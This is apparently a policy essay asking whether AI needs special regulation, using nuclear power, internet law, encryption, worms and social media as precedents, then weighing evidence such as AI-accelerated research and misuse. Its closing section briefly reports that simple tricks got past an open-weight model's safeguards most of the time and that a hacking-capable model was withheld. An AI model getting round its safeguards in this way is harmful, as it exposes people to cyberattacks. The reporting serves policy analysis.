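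American export controls already rely on this. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

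If Moonshot is right, chips constrain AI development more than Kapoor and Narayanan's argument suggests. They think export controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because the public can use models at most a few months behind the best. A rule that doubles the time between a rival's releases could lengthen that lag, though nobody yet knows by how much.

Every new bomb needs its own fissile material, so a country that controls the material controls the number of bombs. Chips don't give the same control over AI, because a trained model is a file. Once a developer has published it or a thief has stolen it, anyone can copy it for almost nothing and run it on far fewer chips than its training required. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given ability, while no discovery will reduce the uranium in a bomb to a few grams. Chip controls can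 slow the development of new models, but they can't recall a model that is already in circulation.

### Did fear stop nuclear power?

Hanson's warning that progress is fragile rests partly on his claim that fear-driven regulation has blocked most of nuclear power's potential for seventy years.

He is right that the fears were out of proportion to the record. The research website Our World in Data has compiled estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, about what 80,000 Americans use in a year.

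| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but estimates of the cancers that Chernobyl will eventually cause vary widely. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1950s, so adding 9,000 deaths, a figure from the World Health Organization, would raise the rate to about 0.12 deaths per terawatt-hour. Adding 60,000, the top of one critical report's range, would raise it to about 0.6, still well below the rate for gas.

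As with aviation, reactors earned this record under special safeguards, so it can't show that they would have been safe without any. The reactor at Chernobyl lacked the heavy containment building that American rules required. The figures do show that excessive caution can also cause deaths, which a regulator who thinks only about reactor accidents will miss. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. The table implies that generating the same electricity from coal would cause nearly 200 more deaths a year, though fewer where coal plants have modern filters.

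It is harder to establish whether regulation stopped the reactors. In 2016 Jessica Lovering and two colleagues published a history of construction costs, excluding interest and adjusted for inflation. American plants begun in 1967 cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity. Those begun five years later cost about $1,800 to $2,500. Plants still unfinished in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, cost from $1,800 to $11,000.

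People who blame regulation point to rules that changed during construction. A builder who had poured concrete might have to tear it out to meet a new standard, while hundreds of workers waited. Regulators also required plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard with no fixed end point, because a plant with more money or better engineering can always reduce doses a little further.

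A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues complicates this account. They found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. But some of the extra supervision was surely there to satisfy inspectors, so the study doesn't cleanly separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management.

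Utilities had also overestimated demand for electricity. They had ordered reactors expecting it to keep growing by about 7% a year, but it grew far more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. They eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, many of them before the Three Mile Island accident.

Other countries provide a rough test of whether special control prevents a large nuclear industry. It did not in South Korea or France, which both license and inspect reactors. Lovering's team found that costs fell in South Korea, where the same companies repeatedly built similar reactors. Korean regulation also had failures, including a scandal over forged safety certificates that shut several reactors in 2012 and 2013. France, which also standardised its designs, gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

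US regulators had already approved the design of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia when they licensed their construction and operation in 2012. The reactors were still finished seven years late and cost more than $30 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. The builders had started before the detailed design was complete, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

Hanson's claim is therefore too strong. Regulation probably accounts for a substantial part of the rise in American costs, especially when rules changed halfway through a project, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the increase. Seventy years is also too long, because American utilities built about a hundred reactors in the first half of that period.

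### Loosening the rules

The United States is now testing the question directly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application. He also told it to rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and to reconsider the "as low as reasonably achievable" standard and the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. The commission's staff were scheduled to take 27 months to review the safety of a reactor that TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, plans to build in Wyoming. They finished in about 18 months, and the commission granted the construction permit early in 2026.

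Faster reviews don't necessarily make the rules better. In January 2026 NPR reported that the Department of Energy had rewritten its safety orders for a group of experimental reactors and shared them with the companies involved, but not with the public. If licensing was the main obstacle, reactors approved under the new rules should cost much less than Vogtle. TerraPower doesn't expect to finish its reactor until about 2030, so the final costs won't be known for years.

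Congress had promised revision in 1946 but set no timetable, and each change had to wait until enough powerful people wanted it. By contrast, the NIH revised its guidelines on recombinant DNA every few months once evidence began to accumulate. Nuclear regulators also had to answer for accidents in 1979 and 1986, while nobody held them responsible for deaths from coal.

The break-even rule helps explain why some uses of a technology can deserve strict rules and others lighter ones. Restricting bomb material prevents an enormous loss and deprives very few people of anything useful. Each additional rule on power stations prevents a much smaller loss and may keep a coal plant running. Governments can treat bomb material and reactor fuel differently because they can measure the difference. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, so an inspector who finds uranium enriched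 to 90% in a fuel factory knows that something is wrong.

Even the line between reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium is less clear than it looks, because enriching uranium to 5% for a reactor takes most of the work needed to reach the 90% used in weapons. It is harder still to separate safe from dangerous uses of AI. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software does the same work whether the hospital or a criminal is using it, and a regulator can't tell which by measuring the model.

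## The internet: ordinary law, with exemptions

In the 1990s American legislators treated the internet almost the opposite way from nuclear power. Nobody needed a licence to start a website, and no agency inspected one before it went online. People who make the base-rate argument therefore like to cite the internet. But Congress also excused internet companies from some of the law that applied to everyone else.

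### The Framework and the shield

In July 1997 the Clinton White House published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which asked governments to avoid undue restrictions on online trade and let industry regulate itself where possible. Officials argued that business models changed so fast that new rules, especially those written for one technology, would be out of date by the time they took effect. They correctly expected online commerce to be worth tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century; American retailers alone sold about $28 billion online in 2000.

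The policy had conditions. Clinton said at the launch that a hands-off approach "must not mean indifference" to protecting children (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). Congress acted on that in 1998 by requiring websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Officials had also promised to reconsider if industry failed to protect privacy. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 1998 that it had not yet seen effective self-regulation, but 25 years later Congress still hadn't passed a general privacy law.

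By then Congress had changed libel law for online services. Under ordinary American law, a newspaper is liable for a libel it prints, even if somebody else wrote it. A bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, of the libel. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024) describes how judges first applied these rules online. In 1991 a federal judge treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a bookshop because CompuServe didn't control what people posted. In 1995 a New York judge treated its rival Prodigy as a newspaper because Prodigy removed offensive messages. A company could therefore reduce its liability by not moderating.

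Congress reversed the Prodigy decision in 1996 with Section 230, under which no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. The section does not change federal criminal law or copyright law.

Courts read Section 230 broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, an unknown user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts that celebrated the attack and gave Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement, received threats. AOL took it down at his request, but a similar one replaced it. He argued that AOL, once warned, was at least as responsible as a bookshop would be. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 ruled out that claim too.

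In 1998, Congress gave online services a narrower exemption for copyright. It protected them from damages over users' piracy only if they removed the material when the owner complained. A record company could therefore make a service choose between deleting a song and risking a lawsuit, but Zeran could not force that choice over the false advertisement that brought him threats.

Goldman (2009), in *The Third Wave of Internet Exceptionalism*, classes Section 230 as special treatment because it favours online publishers over offline ones that publish identical content. Jonathan Zittrain, in *CDA 230 Then and Now*, calls it a "subsidy of digital over analog" and says Yelp and Wikipedia arguably couldn't exist without it. The claim about Yelp and Wikipedia may be too strong, because the European Union has protected websites only until they learn of illegal content since 2000, and Wikipedia operates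 there too. However, most of the biggest services started in the United States.

Aviation achieved its safety record under special safeguards. As the internet grew, Congress exempted its services from part of ordinary liability, so nobody knows which services would have survived full liability or how much harm it would have prevented.

Goldman would require regulators to explain how the internet differs before they write special rules for it. In 2005 a Texas website offered to let customers shoot live animals by remote control, and more than three dozen states banned the practice without explaining why it was worse than ordinary hunting. His test is sensible, and it applies equally to exemptions from ordinary law.

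### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, thought the internet needed hardly any law of its own. At a 1996 conference on cyberspace, he compared internet law to a "law of the horse". Courts hear cases about people who buy horses or get kicked by them, but he argued that a student learns more from the general law of contracts and injuries than from a course on horses.

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) applied this to copying. Computers made copying cheaper, as the printing press and the photocopier had, and lawmakers hadn't worked out what to do about photocopiers. He wrote that cheaper copying might call for more prosecutors, but that "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance." This is very close to the base-rate argument about cost-reducing innovations. He also expected lawyers' predictions about computers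 to be wrong, so he preferred rules that people could easily reverse by making their own deals.

Easterbrook predicted that computers would make both copying and payment cheaper. Each file would carry its own terms, and software would collect the money. He was broadly right about this remedy, though it took more than a decade to arrive. Streaming services eventually did something similar for music, but only after Napster had let millions of people swap songs for free from 1999 and American record companies' revenue had roughly halved.

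The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had been in the audience, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that law is only one of four things that constrain behaviour. The others are social norms, prices and architecture, his term for the way the world is built. A wall stops people from looking into a house whether or not the law forbids it. Online, the architecture is software, which a programmer can change.

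Laws often depend on architecture without anyone noticing. A ban on selling pornography to children works in a shop because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is ten years old, but a website in 1999 received only a request for a page. A shopper would notice an employee who followed her around and wrote down everything she looked at, but a website could record the same information without her knowing. Lawmakers then have to change either the law or the software. In the published introduction to *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig agrees that not every specialised subject would teach this lesson and makes the claim only for cyberspace.

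Spam tested both views. Lessig blamed its low cost, reporting that ten million addresses sold for about $100. Volunteers kept blacklists of careless mail systems, and one of these lists blocked messages from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Lessig thought a law that raised the cost of spam would be simpler and fairer. Congress passed one in 2003, but spam kept growing for years, and better filters were the main thing keeping it out of people's inboxes. Lessig was right about the cause but probably expected too much of the law.

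Easterbrook was right about much online conduct, since fraud committed by email is still fraud. Lessig's reply works where an old law relied on a physical fact that the new technology removed. Whether a technology has removed such a fact is a better test of whether it needs its own rules than how new or cheap it is.

### Which old medium the internet resembled

The 1996 act that contained Section 230 also made it a crime to show "indecent" or "patently offensive" material to minors online, with up to two years in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down most of those provisions in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997).

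The government relied on earlier cases about broadcasting, where speech has weaker protection than in print. Those cases rested on a long history of regulation, a shortage of frequencies, and the way programmes reach people at home without their asking. The Court found that none of this applied online, and gave internet speech full protection. The judges had to choose a reference class, because "ordinary treatment" meant weaker protection if the internet was like television and full protection if it was like a pamphlet.

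*Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to regulate speech. In Teaching American History's excerpts from the case, Justice John Paul Stevens presumed, without evidence to the contrary, that regulating what people say hinders free exchange more than it encourages it. He held that freedom of expression outweighed any "theoretical but unproven benefit of censorship".

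The decision also relied on how the internet worked at the time. The trial court had found that users seldom came across explicit material by accident and that most non-commercial websites couldn't afford to check ages. The first finding is harder to apply to an automated feed that chooses what a child sees next.

### Instructions for making bombs

The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, and senators soon turned to the bomb-making instructions available online. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such information on the internet. Opponents pointed out that encyclopedias describe explosives too. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Feinstein replied that an encyclopedia informs people, whereas some of this material instructs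 them, and that a computer could distribute it within minutes. Opponents also argued that conspiracy law already covered people who help to commit a crime.

The Senate twice passed a version of a law on bomb-making instructions by unanimous consent, and House-Senate negotiators twice removed it, according to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997). They asked for a study instead. In April 1997 the Department of Justice supported a new law but warned that the First Amendment would severely limit a broad one. Congress passed a law in 1999, after the massacre at Columbine High School, where the killers had brought home-made bombs. As the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains, the law applies only if the person giving the instructions intends them for a violent federal crime, or knows that the recipient does.

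Some of what the senators feared did happen. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people, had followed instructions in an online al-Qaeda magazine. But bombings in the United States did not multiply as the internet spread. One likely reason is that a bomber also needs materials, practice and a willingness to kill, which a web page does not supply.

AI developers can take only limited reassurance from that record. Unlike a web page, a chatbot can answer questions and tell a user what he did wrong. The 1999 law would also rarely apply to developers, because they usually don't want anyone to commit a crime or know which user is planning one.

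### The fight over encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American officials feared that criminals and terrorists would use it to defeat wiretaps, so they classed strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it.

In the mid-1990s companies could generally export only products with short encryption keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every possible 128-bit key would take 2^88 times as long, which is impractical.

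The government also wanted access to encrypted communications within the United States. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold part of a spare key. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how a user could keep the encryption but block the government's access, and few people bought the device. Investigators also spent three years deciding whether to prosecute Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program had spread abroad over the internet, before dropping the case in 1996. The 1997 Framework warned against rules for particular technologies, but even it promoted "key recovery", under which someone would keep a copy of the user's key that police could obtain.

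Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed that short keys were insecure by building a machine for under $250,000 that cracked a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In January 2000 the government lifted most of its restrictions on exporting commercial encryption.

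For years, officials' fears about encryption looked exaggerated. American police reported encountering it in 16 wiretaps in 2001, and they read the messages in all of them. Then phone makers and messaging companies began to encrypt by default. In 2019 police encountered encryption in 464 wiretaps and failed to break it in more than 400. The officials' prediction came partly true about twenty years later, though by then police could also use phones to get location records and other evidence that no detective had in 1995.

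Meanwhile strong encryption protected shopping, banking and medical records, and the alternatives had their own dangers. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone networks, and the hackers reportedly reached systems that companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised people at risk to use encrypted messaging. The old export rules also did damage. In 2015 researchers found that roughly a third of secure websites still accepted the weak export keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

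In the break-even rule, a back door could have a negative *r*, because it helps police but also gives criminals and foreign spies something to break into. The wiretap figures show that giving up the back door also had a downside. Neither side has a good estimate of how many crimes each choice prevented.

### Worms and patches

In February 2000 a 15-year-old in Montreal knocked Yahoo, Amazon and eBay offline by flooding them with traffic. Three months later the ILOVEYOU worm, a program that emailed itself to everyone in a victim's address book, spread around the world from the Philippines. Investigators found a suspect, but prosecutors dropped the charges because the country's general law did not cover what he had done. Legislators there filled the gap within weeks, too late for that case.

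Later worms spread faster than any legislature could respond. Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001. In January 2003 the Slammer worm initially doubled the number of machines it had infected every eight and a half seconds, and it reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, but many administrators hadn't installed it.

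Software companies did respond. In 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company stopped work on Windows for about two months to look for flaws. It began issuing monthly patches in 2003 and turned on a firewall by default in 2004. Other firms later paid outsiders to report bugs. Kapoor and Narayanan count these changes as a success for resilience but concede that government action to improve security might have reduced the damage.

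Liability played very little part here. Software licences usually disclaim responsibility for losses, so customers paid for the cleanup, and Microsoft acted largely because it feared losing them. The repair was also incomplete. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Slow patching matters more now that AI finds flaws quickly.

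### Social media and children

Depression among American teenagers rose sharply after about 2012, as smartphones and Instagram spread. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in a 2024 bestseller that phones and social media were a major cause. The timing fits, but many other things changed in those years.

Surveys mostly show a weak connection between adolescents' use of digital technology and their well-being. In 2019 Amy Orben, whose account of technology panics supports premise 1, and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 adolescents. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Surveys like these can't show whether phones make children unhappy or unhappy children use phones more.

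Better-designed studies do find some harm, at least among young adults. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, and in 2022 three economists used the staggered dates to compare students who had access with students who didn't yet. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to roughly the 53rd percentile for poor mental health. In a later experiment, researchers paid adult users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. These effects are small, but a small average effect can include severe harm to a few people, and billions of people use these services.

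In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research on social media and adolescent health. It did not find enough support to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

Competition is also a poor guide to whether users are better off. In one experiment, American students wanted about $59 on average to give up TikTok for a month while their classmates stayed on it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, leave together. Many used TikTok mainly because the others did, so its popularity was weak evidence that they were glad it existed.

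Courts and legislatures acted before researchers agreed. Section 230 blocked many suits over what users post, so lawyers challenged the products' design, such as endless feeds. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* reports that such claims have had mixed results. Two succeeded in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe children were on its services. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used their services since childhood. The companies said they would appeal. The Los Angeles verdict adds little to the scientific evidence, because the jury didn't have to decide what social media does to teenagers in general.

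In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that the majority distinguished this law from the one in *Reno* because the earlier law effectively banned speech between adults, while the Texas law only burdened it. More than 20 states have similar laws. The ruling leaves open whether states can restrict children's use of social media as a whole, and lower courts have blocked several attempts. In May 2025 Congress also required platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request, which is similar to what Zeran had asked for three decades earlier.

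Australia went furthest. Since 10 December 2025, the largest social media companies have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Parents can't exempt their children. By mid-January 2026 the companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure measures enforcement, but not how many children lost access, since some had several accounts and others got past the checks. It also doesn't measure whether anyone feels better. Denmark and Malaysia have announced age limits too.

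The Australian limit is a precaution that restricts every child in order to protect those whom social media would harm. It may also produce the evidence its supporters lacked. Almost all of a child's classmates are under the same rule, so researchers can study what happens when a whole group leaves social media, which experiments on single users can't show.

### When waiting worked

Waiting worked fairly well against worms. The damage was obvious within hours, experts agreed on the cause, and a patch could fix it. Microsoft also wanted the problem fixed, because insecure software was bad for business.

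Social media had none of these advantages. The harm, if the critics are right, built up slowly in children who had other troubles too. Redesigning the product to hold their attention less would cost Meta money, since nearly all of the more than $160 billion it earned in 2024 came from advertising. Facebook was 22 years old when the first juries ruled against Meta. Congress has narrowed Section 230 itself only once since 1996, for sex trafficking in 2018. By the time anyone could measure the harm, billions of people had built habits around these services and the companies could pay for a long fight. This difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

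A rule requiring companies to share internal data with outside scientists might have shortened the wait. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research in which some teenage girls told the company that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Outside scientists had spent years working from crude surveys while Facebook held better data. Sharing it would have been a small burden and would not have committed anyone to a ban.

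The internet's record is a much poorer guide to sudden, permanent harms. The worst internet worms cost billions of dollars, but people could rebuild the infected computers.

AI companies may also start with less protection than internet companies had. Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, but a chatbot composes its own answers, and the two legislators who wrote the section have said that it doesn't cover those answers. If courts agree, ordinary law will be stricter for AI than it was for social media. A new exemption from liability for AI developers would then be special treatment, and its supporters would have to justify it, just as people who make the base-rate argument ask supporters of special safeguards to justify theirs.

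## What evidence would show that AI is different

Congress could justify special controls on nuclear technology in 1946 because physicists had identified the property that made it different. Premise 4 of the base-rate argument is that nobody has yet identified such a property in AI. People usually argue about this premise by citing what the latest models can or can't do, without first agreeing on what evidence would settle it.

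### A definition by function

In his 2015 article *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo defined a technology as exceptional when bringing it into general use requires systematic change to law or legal institutions, either to preserve the existing balance of values or to replace it.

Calo's definition is demanding because it requires a systematic change to the law. After the ILOVEYOU worm, legislators in the Philippines filled only a single gap in the criminal law. Aircraft required much broader changes. Under an old doctrine, landowners owned the air above their land without limit, so a farmer could in principle have sued every airline that crossed it. American courts and legislators had to rewrite property law and set up a federal system of licences. Aircraft were therefore probably exceptional by Calo's definition, while the spreadsheet was not, even though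 it changed almost every office in the world.

A technology can be exceptional in this sense without being dangerous, since lawmakers might have to change the law just to let people use something good. To answer premise 4, anyone who proposes a way that AI is different should therefore explain why one of the ordinary controls would fail, and name an observation that is likely if they are right and unlikely if AI is ordinary.

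### How far an observation should move a base rate

Two good pieces of evidence can offset a base rate that looks decisive. Suppose someone starts with a 1% chance that AI is exceptional, or odds of 1 to 99, and then observes something ten times as likely if AI is exceptional as if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, the odds are multiplied by ten and become 10 to 99, which is a chance of 10/109, or about 9%. A second, independent observation of the same strength raises the odds to 100 to 99, or a chance of about 50%.

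The multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, depends on what both hypotheses predict. High exam scores, for example, barely change the odds. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the "AI 2027" team, whose scenario has AI becoming superhuman within a few years. Both teams thought AI would probably soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, so that result would give neither team much reason to change its mind.

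Independent evidence is harder to get. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, a single improvement in that process can help models write better code, find more software flaws and prove more theorems, all in the same month. Someone who multiplies the odds by ten for each of these results counts the same improvement three times. Once the first result has shown that models got better, the second might be only 1.5 times as likely if AI is exceptional as if it is not. The two results together then bring the odds to 15 to 99, or about 13%, instead of the 50% they would give if they were independent.

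### AI that speeds up AI research

A rule written in response to an injury has to take effect while the product is still in use. If AI systems did most of the research behind their successors, each generation might come sooner than the last, and the rules would then always concern a model that nobody used any more. Evidence that each generation of AI was speeding up the development of the next would therefore suggest that AI is different. A single jump in speed would be weaker evidence, because a new method can cause one in any industry.

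METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 looking for such acceleration inside Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers studied data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without that help.

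The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check it.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded. It agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

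Another possible explanation is that METR measured a one-off change that reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that jump, because agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but the leading edge of the field did not speed up twice. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which is consistent with this explanation.

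A second set of figures came from OpenAI in November, when Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 models on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

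The sevenfold figure again has an ordinary rival explanation. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. A company catching up in this way will show a steep line for a while even if AI contributed nothing. Later models would help distinguish the explanations, because the line should flatten once the backlog is used up but stay steep if a feedback loop is driving it.

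Loss is also only a partial measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and warned that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Two broad capability indexes don't show the break that appears in the loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note.

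The most direct test is whether AI can do the part of research that isn't coding. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research and recruited 24 human experts. The humans and models only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip. A model scored 2 if it reached a given result in half the computing time the best expert needed.

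Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 did outperform the experts, but by an uncertain margin. Scores doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

But the quality of the final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models now reach the experts' results much sooner, but they have not pulled ahead at the same rate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, as real research often does, the scores of the two models they tested fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure. They also searched 540 final submissions and about 1,600 experiments from the best runs for an idea with a wholly new component, and found none. They found none in the human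 submissions either, so forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

This evidence is better than what existed a year ago. AI is speeding up AI research, probably by a lot at one company. We would expect these results from a closed loop, but also from a useful tool combined with a new training method. The likelihood ratio in favor of a closed loop is probably closer to two than ten, at least for people who can't read the redacted pages.

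### How fast AI spreads

A technology that entered most workplaces within two or three years could spread too fast for courts and agencies to adapt to it as they normally do. If AI were spreading that fast, many occupations should be shrinking at once and output per worker should be rising steeply.

American employment figures don't show that AI is different. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Call centres are an exception. Global employment in them is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio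 Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). A fall of 5% in nearly three years is painful for the people concerned, but other industries have declined as fast without anyone calling the cause exceptional.

The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that such figures measure the wrong adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals, which take years to approve a diagnostic tool. The AI Futures Project replied that doctors weren't waiting for approval, and cited a study in which 76% of them used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In its view, the most aggressive users determine the pace, and the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

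A doctor can use AI on a phone without the approval of a hospital committee, which is one of the ordinary controls that slow adoption is supposed to give time to work. National employment figures wouldn't show this. Nor would they show an AI company automating its own research, because a few thousand researchers are too small a share of 160 million workers.

The ordinary labour figures are weak evidence for premise 4. Suppose such figures were 95% likely by now if AI is ordinary and 80% likely if it is exceptional in some other way. Seeing them would then lower a 9% chance that AI is exceptional to about 8%.

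### Cheap misuse on a large scale

If AI let thousands of unskilled people carry out attacks that used to need a team of specialists, police and courts would face too many cases to pursue, as they do with email fraud, and lawsuits would recover little because few attackers could pay. Evidence of this would be damage growing faster than defences, with much of it caused by people who could not have done it before.

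The best data come from software security. More than 100,000 flaws had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI and finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

That steady share is only partly reassuring. If the total doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws recorded in October, so this year's share may still rise. On the other hand, most of these flaws were already in the software before anyone recorded them, and finding a flaw is the first step to fixing it. A count of exploited flaws also doesn't measure damage, since one flaw in a widely used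 program can do more harm than a thousand in obscure ones.

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), it gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Companies rarely decline to sell their best product, but this decision is evidence only of what Anthropic believed, and a reputation for having a dangerously capable model can be good for business.

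The release of GLM-5.3 about five months later is more informative. This open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI can also build complete attacks on its own. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, found that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

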